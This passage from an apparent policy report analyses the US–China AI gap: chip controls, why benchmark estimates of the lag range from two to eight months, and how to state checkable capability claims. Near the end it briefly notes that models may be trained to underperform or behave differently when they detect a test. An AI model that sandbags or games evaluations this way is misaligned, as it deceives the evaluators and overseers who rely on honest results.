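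Fear of falling behind China had also helped weaken the procedure that might have caught the problem earlier. The White House had planned a 90-day review of frontier models' cyber abilities. Industry leaders objected that it would slow American AI development relative to China, and President Trump cut it to 30 days, according to R Street. His executive order of 2 June also ruled out mandatory approval before release. Ten days later, the government imposed a much harsher restriction with less process than the review would have involved.

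### Tightening only if a claim is confirmed

In November 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN that the United States would tighten its chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report. Under this approach, officials would confirm the claim before acting on it, as they could have done with Anthropic in June.

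Such a promise gives companies a reason to prevent smuggling, since they can avoid new restrictions by keeping their chips out of China. It also gives the government a reason to investigate. But while officials look for proof, smugglers can move more chips, and Chinese companies can stockpile them if they expect the rules to tighten.

Hassett's condition was not the only thing holding back new controls. BIS had issued the remote-access rule two weeks earlier, and federal prosecutors had already charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. A condition is useful only if officials say in advance what would meet it. They could promise to act if investigators traced a given number of the newest chips to Chinese data centres.

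Technology may make such a condition easier to apply. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed a system to track where its chips are. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) opposes forcing manufacturers to build tracking into every chip, because foreign buyers might fear that Washington would use it against them. It suggests that buyers in countries of concern should agree to switch on voluntary location checks in return for a licence. The remote-access rule will still depend on data centres' records of their customers, because location data could show that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen but not who was renting one that had stayed in Singapore.

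## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the measures disagree?

The main estimates from 2026 all put the best Chinese AI models behind the best American ones, but the estimated gap ranges from about two to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks each group chooses and how it calculates the gap, so two careful groups can test the same model and get very different answers.

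### Two models, many answers

Several groups have tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

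*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures only hacking skills. It uses short tasks that each test a particular skill, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks.

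These are the resulting gaps in months:

| Tester | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Benchmarks it chose (only coding for GLM-5.2) | 2 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | over 7 | almost 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | not given | 4 |
| CAISI | All subjects | 8 | 6 |

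Other estimates are averages over time. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October, a listing in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

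A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not express the gap in months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

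### How to turn scores into months

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes the simplest method, which Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses. He counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. He uses only one version of the index because the company often changes its tests.

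Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Moonshot had first released the model without its weights on 23 October, and using that release date would make the gap 52 days.

A lead measured this way grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases a better model. Suppose a rival releases a model every four months, and each one is two months behind on the day it appears. The gap then grows from two months to six between releases, and averages four. People who measure it on release day, when interest is highest, will get the smallest number.

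The estimated gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November). Kimi K2.6 had therefore caught up with a model that was more than eight months old, but American developers had been ahead of its score for only five months, which is the better measure of their lead. CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 uses the first method, counting from the release of the older model that the Chinese one caught up with. However, CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's best models and found that the lines were about eight months apart.

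Epoch AI also has to decide when two uncertain scores count as equal. It randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these resamples. This rule gives the average gap of four months. If the open-weight model must have the higher central estimate, the gap is six months. Because the 5% rule favors the trailing model when scores are uncertain, poorer data would tend to make the gap look smaller.

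A third answer comes from dividing the gap by the speed of progress. The average gap in Epoch AI's study was 8 index points, and Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

#### Looking forward

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes these backward-looking gaps from the forward-looking one, which is how long the trailing side will take to reach today's best score. The second is a forecast and much less certain.

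Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports estimates from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models. Mozilla compared open and closed models using data on the longest tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

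If those rates continued, open models would reach today's closed level in about three months and overtake closed models in about 11. The second figure depends on both trends staying the same for almost a year. Epoch AI's average gap widened instead, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

### What does a 2.7% gap mean?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported the smallest gap of the year, though in different units from the other estimates. It concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%.

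The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

The division has no clear meaning, because only differences between ratings matter. In the usual chess formula, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model is

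1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the difference in points. For a difference of 39, this is about 56%. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, people would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would rise to 8.4%. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of a rating is like a percentage of a temperature in Celsius.

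The percentage gap also depends on which rating it is divided by. The AI Index reports the lead of closed models over open ones as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in its main text, apparently from the same 49-point gap.

A 56% preference is a small lead, so Stanford HAI was right that voters could barely separate the two models. But a model can win votes with clear, pleasant answers and still be much worse at difficult work. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise a model's Arena rating by adapting it to the site.

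CAISI's results look very different on a similar scale. It uses item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28. With that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

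### Why the estimates differ

#### Choice of tasks

V4 Pro's distance from GPT-5.5 depends heavily on what CAISI asked the models to do:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Advanced school mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
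| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models get nearly all the mathematics right, so that test cannot show which is more capable. A developer that mainly reports results from such tests can truthfully say it has caught up.

The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions aren't public, which makes it much harder for developers to train on them. *How far behind are open models?* found across 17 benchmarks that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may work harder to raise their scores on public tests, and that its own estimate may therefore understate the gap.

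CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. But it also chose to give its five subjects equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro did poorly, counted for a fifth of the total.

The report on GLM-5.2 lists no test of abstract reasoning. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI gives both scores, yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it matched with V4 Pro. GLM-5.2's greater skill at hacking and the change of tests may each explain part of this difference. The fall in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

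#### Prompts and budgets

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher when CAISI gave it a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models it tested, and says its results probably slightly underestimate what they can do.

Developers like to show their models at their best. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which usually produces far more text than rival models do in similar tests. He guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind.

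Official testers can get different results for the same model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, with a margin of about one point, on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome. Two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. The difference of about three points is more than a quarter of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

#### Access

CAISI could download V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and run them on its own servers. It reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up properly. Kimi K3 was harder to test because its weights were not yet public, and the way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests the two institutes could run. Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the scores for other models.

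The measured gap also depends on which American models are counted. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. Leaving it out would make the American lead look smaller. CAISI also had access to American models without some of the safeguards that restrict public users. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what American companies can build, but it overstates what most customers can do with those companies' models.

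Comparing open models with closed ones is also slightly different from comparing China with the United States, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and some American companies publish weights. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release, by Raschka's measure.

Even when anyone can download a model, most people may be unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model of any size was three points behind the leader, but the best one that fits on a single server was about 10 points behind. This limit matters to an official worried about small criminal groups, but not to one worried about a foreign government.

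### What would a common measurement need?

Officials could compare estimates more easily if testers gave both countries' models the same tasks under the same conditions, kept some questions secret, published their uncertainty and repeated the test regularly. Existing work supplies parts of this:

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking together | A similar joint test of general ability |
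| Fixed conditions | CAISI gives models the same tools and budgets, and Raschka keeps to one version of an index | A stable set of subjects in CAISI's overall score |
| Held-out questions | CAISI's PortBench | A way for outsiders to check that the questions are sound |
| Stated uncertainty | Epoch AI gives a range of 7 to 11 points for the gap in scores | A similar range for the gap in months |
| Regular repetition | CAISI has tested several major Chinese models since 2025 | A fixed timetable |

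Of these groups, CAISI comes closest to providing a common measurement. It has tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and its earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking used some of the same subjects. But it tests models when they come out, which is when the gap is smallest, and its overall results combine subjects in which the gap varies widely into one number. It also belongs to an agency that, in CAISI's words, works to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so Chinese officials have little reason to treat its results as neutral.

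A fixed test eventually becomes too easy, because models get nearly everything right. Testers can replace the old questions after giving several models both the old and the new ones. Item response theory then places all the questions on one scale, so a score from 2028 remains comparable with one from 2026. Some tests also contain many invalid questions, up to 42% in one widely used mathematics benchmark, according to a review cited by Stanford HAI.

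Governments have started working on shared methods. An international network on AI measurement met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up best practice, according to UK AISI. A useful early step would be to publish every estimate by subject and under both of Epoch AI's rules. This would take almost no extra work and would show readers how much of a change in the estimates came from the models rather than from the choice of subject or rule.

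Better measurement could make both countries less careful if it showed that they were very close, as happens in some race models.

### Would better measurement reduce the fear?

Qian argues that the fear of China is mainly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they look for evidence that supports a fear they already have, and then use it to oppose any slowing of American AI.

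Much of that evidence concerns the inputs to AI development rather than the resulting models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, despite worries that Chinese researchers are going home. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western material.

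These answers rebut the bad arguments well, and they suggest that a more accurate benchmark would leave many people's views unchanged. Someone who thinks electricity will decide the race won't change their mind on learning that V4 Pro is eight months behind instead of four.

Qian's claim that the measurements are reassuring is less convincing, because a country can be behind and still be catching up. UK AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Qian writes that Epoch AI's index shows China nowhere close to catching up, but a gap that has been as small as four months is hard to describe that way. An official alarmed by the AI Index's statement that the gap had "effectively closed" was relying on a respectable source.

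Washington has therefore never had a common measurement that could test her argument. Her evidence about what officials think comes largely from conversations on a visit, which can show that the fear exists but not how better information would affect it. Researchers could find out by asking officials to estimate the gap, showing half of them a clear set of results and comparing which policies the two groups then supported.

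Part of the fear is that China might put weaker models to use in factories and armed forces faster than the United States uses stronger ones. No test of models can measure this. Qian considers the popular forms of this argument ill-informed, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Can the United States slow down within its lead?

The size of the lead matters most to people who want to give up some of it by slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Even with this slowdown, he expected progress to "still seem fast".

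The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists three steps in his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, with an exemption from competition law. Third, governments would seek agreements with China, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and perhaps ending with a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days.

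The American lead limits the second step. Amodei warned that if democratic countries slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the estimate. Measure the lead in months of progress at the normal speed. If American companies work at half speed and Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month:

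| Lead at the start | Time at half speed before the lead is gone | Time before it falls to two months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | none |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 12 months |

By CAISI's figures for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, American companies could have worked at half speed for a year and still been two months ahead, but by DeepSeek's own figures they could hardly have slowed down at all without losing their lead.

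The calculation probably understates the time available, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. But it also treats every month of progress as equal. Mowshowitz observes that Chinese models are fewer months behind than they used to be, "but the months are denser now". If AI is speeding up its own development, a four-month lead could contain more progress than an eight-month lead did two years ago.

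#### Slowing down and widening the lead

Amodei also wants to make the lead as large as possible through chip controls and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible in principle. If American companies worked at half speed, a lead of eight months would last 16 months with China at its normal speed, but 32 months if controls cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of that speed.

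The third step is the difficult one, because China has less reason to negotiate with a country that is trying to hold it back. The newspaper cites a model in which the leader is willing to pause but the trailing side races to overtake it. In that model, the trailing side stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop. Sharing information about dangerous incidents with China might therefore do more to help reach an agreement than tighter controls would.

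Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead should be measured in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China, rather than in months. He argues that computing power will increasingly act like a larger staff as AI takes over more of the research, so the United States could slow down and still speed up again later. Computing power has a true zero, so this ratio has a clear meaning, unlike a percentage of an Arena rating. The ratio is still uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many chips China rents abroad or smuggles in. Parrack also considers whether China could pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

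#### How large a lead is enough?

Nobody has given a number for how large a lead is enough. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and on that view no lead would be large enough to put at risk. Amodei's aim of the largest possible lead also sets no limit, and neither did the White House's 2022 aim for chips.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. The question has an answer when the purpose is specific. UK AISI, for example, treats the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If hospitals and power companies need six months to repair the flaws that the newest models can find, a four-month lead is too short but an eight-month lead is enough. Whether CAISI or DeepSeek is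 right therefore matters a great deal for such a purpose.

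## What must a capability claim say before it can be checked?

Nobody can check the claim that "China has caught up in AI", because two careful people could test the same models and still disagree about whether it is true. For them to reach the same answer, the claim must specify nine things: the actor, the system and its version, the task, the test conditions, the comparison, the threshold, the date, the confidence and the evidence that would refute it.

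### The nine parts

The actor is the organisation that has the capability. "China" can mean a company in Beijing, the government or the army, and one of them may have a model that the others can't use.

A capability claim must give the version of both the system and the test. In July 2026, *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Moonshot's model a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Three months later, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed the same model at 44 and its successor at 55, apparently because the index had changed. Anyone who compared the successor's 55 with the old 57 would think that Moonshot's models had got worse, but the successor scored 11 points higher than the earlier model in the later listing.

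A capability claim should name a task that a tester can watch a model do, such as taking control of a computer through a known flaw in its browser. "Good at hacking" is too vague.

Test conditions can change a result as much as the choice of model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, addresses this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance asks testers to record how much reasoning effort they allowed, how many attempts they made, whether safeguards were on and which company hosted the model. The host matters because some providers run a compressed version that performs worse. The guidance also tells testers to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because tuning prompts to the final questions would inflate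 the score.

A comparison of two models should use scores from the same tester. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 67%. Comparing Artificial Analysis's score for Kimi with Moonshot's score for Claude would put Kimi ahead.

A capability claim needs a threshold because "can" doesn't specify how often a model succeeds. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed their whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The claim that a model "can" complete the attack is true of all three, even though an attacker could rely on only the two American models.

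A capability claim should include the date when it will be true and the date when somebody will check it. It should also include confidence as a number, because "probably" can mean 55% to one person and 90% to another.

People who make capability claims most often leave out what evidence would prove them wrong. During the missile gap, the US Air Force could explain every photograph that showed no launch sites by saying the sites were somewhere else. Betting markets are better at specifying this evidence, because their customers lose money when the wording is unclear. A market listed in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos* specifies which leaderboard will decide the bet, the hour at which to read it, and what happens if the website is down for a week.

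### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth had no definition of what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions for the rest were contested. Only 53% included evidence of validity, 16% used statistics to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

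Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. It is a popular set of school mathematics problems that researchers use to measure reasoning. A model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve them, so a wrong answer may not reflect a failure of reasoning. Models also scored significantly lower on similar new questions written by other researchers, probably because they had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but citing it as evidence of logical reasoning in general is a problem.

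The review covers papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer tests from companies and governments. But reporting was still poor in 2026. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting that a second tester would need. One missing setting was enough to count, so this figure makes reporting look worse than it is. For anyone who wants to set a threshold, it is more worrying that only one party had reported the result for 98% of model-benchmark pairs. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. A threshold a few points above a rival's current score therefore means little unless it specifies who runs the test.

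Naming a benchmark may not be enough to identify the test that was run. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, developers sometimes modify public benchmarks heavily without clearly explaining the changes.

A claim is also easier to check if it says whether it covers only the test questions or all similar problems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common methods confuse different notions of performance and measure uncertainty badly. Kimi K3, for example, failed to take full control of the browser software through any of 41 flaws. If those flaws were a random sample, a model that succeeds on 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 in about one test in 20. The result therefore leaves open whether Kimi K3 could succeed on similar ones.

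### Rewriting Elon Musk's prediction

On 18 June 2026, Musk replied "Probably Q1" to a post about when China would have a model to match Anthropic's Fable 5. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk gave no year. The website KOCPC took him to mean the first quarter of 2026, which was already over, while most readers assumed 2027. Tang gave no date, though Shen, in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, took the reply to mean before the end of 2026. Neither Musk nor Tang said what would count as a match. No customer could have tested Fable 5 that day, because Anthropic had withdrawn it for everyone a few days earlier, after the government barred foreigners from using it.

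Moonshot released Kimi K3 four weeks after the exchange. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its results in web design and mathematics, which can be set beside those from Artificial Analysis and the British and American testers:

| Meaning of "as capable as Fable 5" | Result | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| People like its web-page code as much | Kimi K3 1,679, Fable 5 1,631 | Yes, in July |
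| It does office work as well | Kimi K3 1,543, Fable 5 1,574 | Nearly, in July |
| It solves the hardest mathematics problems as often | Kimi K3 39%, some American models near 90% | Probably not, in July |
| It exploits browser flaws as well | Kimi K3 32%, leading American models 76% | Probably not, in July |
| It scores as high on a combined index | Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently above Fable 5 | Apparently yes, in October |

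The mathematics and hacking results compare Kimi K3 with the best American models, which may not include Fable 5. The last row is an inference from Sebastian Raschka's measurements, in which the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro was the later Fable 5.1. Under the first reading, Tang was right within a month. Musk seems to have meant something broader, because the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* quotes a July statement that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable".

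That phrase also leaves unclear whether the models' safeguards are on. Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos 5, and the official testers switched off the American models' safeguards. With safeguards on, Fable 5 might refuse most hacking tasks and lose to a weaker Chinese model that refuses nothing.

A version that two evaluators could judge in the same way might look like this:

| Part | Specified prediction |
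|---|---|
| Actor | A company with its headquarters in mainland China |
| System | Any one model that the public can download or pay to use, even if the company distilled it from Fable 5 |
| Task | The mix of benchmarks in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index |
| Test conditions | Epoch AI's usual settings, on the public version of each model |
| Comparison | Fable 5 as released in June 2026, not a later version |
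| Threshold | A central estimate at least as high as Fable 5's, on the same edition of the index |
| Date | First such release between 1 January and 31 March 2027, judged on the scores published by 30 April |
| Confidence | 60% |
| Refuting evidence | A qualifying release before 1 January, or none by 31 March |

The 60% is invented, since Musk gave no figure. Tang's version would be the same, but with a release before 1 January 2027. Musk's version has a start date because he was answering an analyst who expected a match in November or December, so he presumably meant it would take longer. Without that date, a December release would make both of them right.

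The prediction should also hold whatever governments do, or else name the policies it assumes. The Hindustan Times points out that American chip controls have tightened since June and may slow Chinese developers. A forecaster who had not mentioned the controls could blame them for a wrong prediction.

The forecasting group Sentinel came close to this standard. It defined a "Fable-level" model as one that scores at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, and it gave a 73% chance that China would have one by March 2027. But in April, its average forecast was that an open-source model with "Mythos-level" capabilities would arrive by mid-December 2026. A reader asked whether the forecasters had changed their minds or only the threshold, and nobody could tell from the two labels.

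Two evaluators may agree even though both are using the wrong test. The specified prediction has little bearing on hacking, for instance, so an official who worries about hacking needs a separate claim about it.

### From a model's score to military power

A model must pass through at least five more steps before it adds to a country's military power. The armed forces need access to the model and to chips that can run it where they will fight. They have to integrate it with their data, weapons and command systems, and train people to use it. They then have to field it in enough units to matter. Finally, it must have an effect in combat against an enemy who is trying to deceive or jam it.

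The Cipher Brief reports that the United States has trouble with the first two steps. Most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut, and the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, says most programmes stall between the prototype and trusted use because they lack clean data, secure systems or clear authority to act.

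Small doubts about each step can make the final outcome unlikely. Suppose an official is certain that a rival has a capable model and thinks each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success by 2028, provided the earlier ones succeed. The chance that the model will affect combat by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Much public argument skips these steps. The Cipher Brief warns that a lead of a few months in models means little, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Yet it also says China can "put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", which at most describes access. It reports that DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's modernisation, but the work is in military healthcare. It also compares the Pentagon's progress with the United States' rank of 24th in AI adoption, which is a figure for the civilian economy.

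The same mistake can make a rival look too weak, since a country that lags on benchmarks may be quicker at the later steps.

Hacking is a partial exception, because an attacker who downloads a capable model can use it the same day. But the simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

A claim about a military force has to be checked against evidence about that force. One such claim is that by the end of 2028, at least three Chinese brigades will have groups of 50 or more drones that continue a coordinated attack after losing contact with their operators. To check it, analysts could look for exercises, deliveries and training, which benchmarks don't cover.

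### Tying a decision to the claim

Officials can write such a claim into the decision. They can buy in stages, name the evidence required before each stage, and set dates for the decision's review and expiry.

#### A purchase

Suppose a government is considering $1 billion of defences against the drone swarms in that example. It could plan the purchase like this:

| Date | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
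| January 2027 | None | Spend $50 million on trying several designs and reserving factory capacity |
| July 2027 | A design stops at least 70% of the drones in a realistic trial | Spend $100 million on equipping one unit |
| January 2028 | At least one Chinese brigade has exercised with such a swarm | Spend $350 million |
| January 2029 | At least three brigades have them | Spend the remaining $500 million |
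| June 2029 | The authority to buy expires | Return unspent money unless officials make a new case |

If a condition is not met, the government holds its money until the next review. The July 2027 condition concerns the equipment rather than China, because the government shouldn't buy a defence that doesn't work, even if the threat is real.

If the government buys in stages and no Chinese brigade ever fields a swarm, it will have spent $150 million instead of $1 billion. If staging adds $100 million to the cost of the full programme, it is still cheaper on average unless the claim is more than about 89% likely to be true.

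That figure leaves out the harm from defences that arrive too late. If the last batch takes a year to build, the government should order it a year before it expects the force to reach the danger point. That may mean ordering when it sees two brigades instead of three. The government could also let officials skip a stage if they find evidence of an imminent attack.

#### A restriction

A restriction can begin with a short pause, because a rival may stockpile while the claim is being checked. Suppose a government hears that a Chinese developer's new model can break into company networks by itself, and wants to stop the developer from renting American chips to train a more dangerous successor. Stated specifically, the claim is that the model completes the simulated network attack in at least 60% of attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt.

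| Time | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A credible report, but no test | Pause new large rentals to this developer and leave existing contracts alone |
| Day 30 | Fewer than 15 successes in 50 attempts | End the pause |
| Day 30 | 15 to 29 successes | Keep the pause and test again with active defenders |
| Day 30 | 30 or more successes | Restrict all large rentals for one year |
| Day 90 | No decisive result | Let the pause expire |
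| One year | Review | Renew only if the danger remains and the developer has had less computing power |

Fifty attempts give a much more reliable result than ten. A model whose true success rate is 50% would reach the 60% threshold by luck in about 38% of ten-attempt tests, but in only about 10% of fifty-attempt tests. Fifty attempts would use up to 5 billion tokens. At the Kimi K3 prices given in R&D World's *China's Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*, that would cost at most $75,000, far less than a mistaken restriction would cost.

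The schedule works best for a model that outsiders can run. A developer that kept its model private could refuse the test and wait for day 90. The government could then extend the pause once. But it shouldn't treat a refusal as proof, because companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from a foreign government.

### Two objections

Fragmentary secret evidence, such as a spy's report that a general is pleased with a new system, is a reason to give a wide range or a low probability, not to make a vague claim. In September 1961, for example, American agencies used highly secret photographs to estimate that the Soviet force had 10 to 25 missile launchers. If officials can't yet name a number, they can write down what they would expect to see within a year if the report were true.

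A precise claim can also expose a source. Publishing a trigger such as "one brigade exercising with 50 drones" would show China roughly what American satellites can see. Officials could keep the trigger secret and publish only the review and expiry dates, which reveal almost nothing about sources. The public would then have to trust that officials had applied the trigger honestly.

The second objection is that rivals will stop just short of any published threshold. Rivals do this, and so do companies. Nvidia, for example, designed the A800 to stay just within US limits on the speed of exported chips.

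Whether it matters that a rival stays below a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. If China fields two swarm brigades instead of three to avoid provoking a purchase, the threshold has prevented some of the danger. But chip speed matters only as a proxy for what a buyer can do with the chips, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

Governments can make thresholds harder to exploit by publishing the capability that concerns them, keeping the test questions secret and using several measures at once. These steps won't stop a developer from hiding its best model or training it to do badly when it recognises a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test. A secret threshold would catch more of this evasion, but it could not deter a rival that didn't know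 what the threshold was.

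## Who can check a claim about a rival's AI?

Testers can find out within weeks what a released AI model can do, and experts have checked some published discoveries even faster. But nobody can yet prove that a rival isn't hiding a stronger model. A government can at best get independent assurance, which is a check by a body that neither made the claim nor gains from the result. How much that body can learn depends mainly on whether it can run the rival's system.

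### What can outsiders test?

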